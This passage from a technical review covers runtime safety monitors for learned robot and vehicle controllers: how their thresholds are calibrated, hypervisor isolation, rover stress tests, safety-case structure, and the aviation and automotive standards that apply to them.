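Zheng and colleagues divide the work between verification and testing. Verification supplies the logical form of the monitor's condition, for example that the predicted state must lie in the recoverable set. It often can't supply every number in that condition, such as how far ahead to predict on a vehicle whose wheels slip. Testing near the boundary provides those numbers, but they rest on empirical evidence and are not guaranteed. The paper is a research agenda with no experiments of its own, but two of the robot designs illustrate the point.

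On the pendulum, the monitor computes xᵀPx, which is 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid from which the baseline can recover. The calculation that produced P justifies switching to the baseline at 1. Nesti and colleagues chose the threshold for handing control back by experiment. They set it at 0.1, about a third of the distance from the centre to the edge. They also omitted the one-step prediction that a proof would need, because computing time was short and the ellipsoid was conservative. They never saw this cause a failure, but without the prediction, the switching condition is supported by testing rather than proof.

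Jäger and colleagues' prediction length shows how much a threshold can depend on where engineers calibrate it. One period was enough in simulations that used the same equations as the proof. Tests in a more realistic simulator, with wheel slip and sensor noise, suggested ten periods. The table compares that simulator's results on a wide circle with totals from the real robot on three circles. The robot totals combine tests with each baseline alone and with both together.

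| Prediction | Largest error in the simulator | Takeovers on the real robot | Violations of the one-metre limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 3.28 m | 48 | 27 |
| 5 periods | 1.22 m | 58 | 36 |
| 10 periods | 0.81 m | 129 | 3 |
| 15 periods | 0.47 m | 70 | 0 |

All three violations at ten periods occurred when both baselines were available. Jäger and colleagues trace them to moments when the monitor switched directly to the faster baseline during a recovery. In the realistic simulator, the same arrangement had stayed within 0.894 metres over ten runs on a winding path. Simulation therefore helped narrow the range, but a value that passed in simulation failed on the real robot.

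The absence of violations at 15 periods is also limited evidence. If 4 percent of takeovers broke the limit, a series of 70 takeovers would contain no violation roughly one time in twenty. For the urban test, Jäger and colleagues used 12 periods, a value they had not tried on the circles.

### Keeping the learned component apart

These tests are weak evidence of safety if a fault in the network's software can stop the supervisor or reach the motors directly. Nesti and colleagues prevent this with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The network runs in one virtual machine under Linux, and the monitor and trusted controller run in another. The hypervisor, CLARE, is a commercial product, and three members of the research team are affiliated with the company that makes it.

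They separate the two sides in several ways:

- **Devices.** On the pendulum, the network's side has no direct access to any sensor or motor in the control loop. On the rover, the trusted side owns the lidar and the motors, while the other side owns the camera and the internet connection.
- **Memory.** The rover's two sides exchange data through two shared buffers. Each side can write to one and only read the other.
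- **Processor time.** Each side has its own processor cores. The hypervisor can also divide the cache and reserve memory bandwidth, so a busy network can't slow the monitor by flooding the memory.
- **Recovery.** The hypervisor can shut down a machine that behaves abnormally and restore a clean copy.

The exchange adds little delay. On the rover, more than 99 percent of 10,000 round trips took 10 microseconds or less. The design work was the larger burden, because the engineers had to divide every port and device between the two machines.

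The trusted side was also more complex on the rover than on the pendulum. The pendulum's monitor runs on one core under a small real-time operating system. The rover's monitor needs two cores and runs on a reduced version of Linux with ROS 2, a large collection of robot software. Nesti and colleagues report unexpected behaviour from ROS 2, probably because of its intricate code. A monitor that depends on so much software is hard to verify, even if its own rules are short.

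On a supervised car, the baseline, the supervisor, the position estimate and the outputs to steering and brakes belong on the trusted side. The optimiser can run on the untrusted side if the trusted side checks each command against the deviation bound and the predicted error, which takes far less time than finding the command. If both sides share a chip, they can still fail together because of the power supply, the hypervisor or a shared sensor. The rover's network and monitor, for example, both use distances from the same lidar.

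### What the rover tests covered

The rover's monitor defines three zones around obstacles. It limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone, and it stops the rover in the innermost zone. After a stop, a person must confirm before the network can drive again.

In a worst-command test, Nesti and colleagues replaced the network's output with a constant command near the rover's top speed of about 3 metres per second and pointed the rover at a wall. The zones slowed it in time. They had set the limits by experiment because the wheels slip on the corridor floor, so the result doesn't carry over to other surfaces. They then threw a cardboard box in front of the rover during a normal drive, and the monitor triggered a stop within one lidar period of 100 milliseconds.

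In the third experiment, a simulated attacker doubled the network's output, allowing commands of up to 2 metres per second. The rover weaved along the corridor and entered the outer two zones, where the monitor reduced its speed. It finished the course without an emergency stop. The attack used a software input that the researchers had provided, so the experiment tested the system's response to bad commands more than its isolation from a real intruder.

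Nesti and colleagues don't report a worst-command test of the side zones, which would steer the rover into a side wall at full speed. They made these zones smaller because the corridor is only two metres wide. They argued that this was safe because the network can't command more than 1 metre per second, but the attack removed that limit.

### Claims, assumptions and evidence

A safety case, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines it, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For a car with a deviation bound, the argument could look like this:

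| Claim | Assumptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The executed command is always within Δ_max of u_R | The supervisor runs on time, and only it can reach the actuators | Proof or review of the clipping code, isolation tests, timing analysis |
| With any such deviation, the car stays within its lateral limit | The speed, load, grip and starting state are within the model's range | Peak gain or invariant set, tests 1 and 2 |
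| The measurements are accurate enough for the baseline | Sensor errors and delays stay below stated limits | Sensor data, test 3 |
| If no command is acceptable, the car stops safely | The tyres have enough grip to brake and steer, and traffic behind can stop | Recoverable set for the emergency rule, test 4 |
| The path is free of obstacles | The detector works within its proven range | A separate argument about perception |

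The claims depend on one another. The first has no bearing on the road without the second, and the second fails if the position estimate is wrong. The table omits test 5 because the trained controller's good behaviour isn't evidence for any of these claims and belongs in a separate argument about performance and comfort.

The designer must also ensure that every assumption holds during the drive. The supervisor can measure speed and message delay directly, but it can't measure the available grip until the tyres begin to slip. The designer therefore has to assume a low value for grip or restrict the car to certain weather. Zheng and colleagues warn against combining proofs, test statistics and field data into a single confidence score, because each depends on different assumptions.

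### How the standards treat a monitor

Aviation has the most direct standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), whose active edition is F3269-21. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that engineers can't certify by traditional methods. The architecture consists of an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, which corresponds to the baseline. These components must meet the assurance level required by a safety assessment. The appendices include a worked example of a machine-learning autopilot and an example of timing requirements.

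ASTM's committee wrote F3269 with unmanned aircraft in mind, though parts of it may apply to manned ones. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues' paper on the revision gives the title of the earlier edition, which referred only to unmanned aircraft. F3269 doesn't cover the integration of hardware and software, so a designer has to find another way to justify the separation of components. A deviation-bounded car also fits the standard's architecture imperfectly, because its baseline contributes to every command instead of taking control only after a switch.

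For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and lets engineers split a requirement between sufficiently independent elements. Engineers could then assign a level D requirement to the supervisor and baseline, and only ordinary quality management to the learned controller. They must show that no single fault can defeat both elements, including a fault in shared sensors or memory. The current edition dates from December 2018. According to the Part 3 entry in DIN's *Road vehicles* project, a revision of that part began in October 2024. A listing for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* gives that part's draft as being at the voting stage in October 2026.

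ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any component failing. For example, Lelkó and Németh's small car left the track when body roll disturbed its laser scanner. Engineers applying the standard look for conditions that trigger such hazards, and for a supervised car they must also include conditions that mislead the supervisor.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this work to machine learning in series-production vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems that can support a safety argument. The August 2024 draft has a clause on architectural measures and a section on designing thresholds, and both are relevant to runtime monitors. ISO has already marked the published first edition for revision.

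UL 4600 applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision and centres on the safety case. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was still listed as the latest in June 2026. According to UL, developers may follow ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 but do not have to. A monitor can therefore be central to the safety case, but the developer still has to argue that the whole vehicle is safe, including its perception and maintenance.

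### What to repeat after an update

If engineers replace only the network, the baseline's proof still applies. More generally, Zheng and colleagues state that engineers needn't verify the whole system again if the new component meets the same obligations at its interfaces and preserves the meaning of the data it exchanges. The table applies this condition to a car with a deviation bound.

| Change | What engineers can reuse | What they must repeat |
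|---|---|---|
| New network with the same inputs, outputs and computing budget | The baseline's proof and tests 1, 2 and 4 | Test 5 and the timing part of test 3 |
| Network that needs a new sensor or more processor time | The baseline's proof and tests 1 and 2 | Isolation tests and tests 3 to 5 |
| New solver or emergency rule | The baseline's proof and test 1 | Tests 2 to 5 |
| New position estimator | The proof, if errors and delays stay within the old limits | All five tests |
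| Wider Δ_max | The vehicle model and the isolation tests | Baseline design, proof and all five tests |
| Different tyres, mass or steering | The isolation tests | Model, baseline design, proof and all five tests |

The first row holds only if no part of the argument relied on a property of the old network. Nesti and colleagues' side zones relied on the network's output never exceeding 1 metre per second. A new network with a wider output range would invalidate them, even though the monitor's code would be unchanged. The trusted side should enforce any such limit itself.

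When the network changes, engineers must also retune any monitor thresholds they set by watching the old network's takeovers, but thresholds based on the worst allowed command remain valid. A change of environment can also make a threshold unsuitable, even without a software update. For example, a prediction length calibrated on dry asphalt may be too short in winter.

F3269 provides for upgrades to the unassured function after initial certification, with the aim of keeping changes to the approval small. ASTM lists faster design iterations and lower costs among the benefits.
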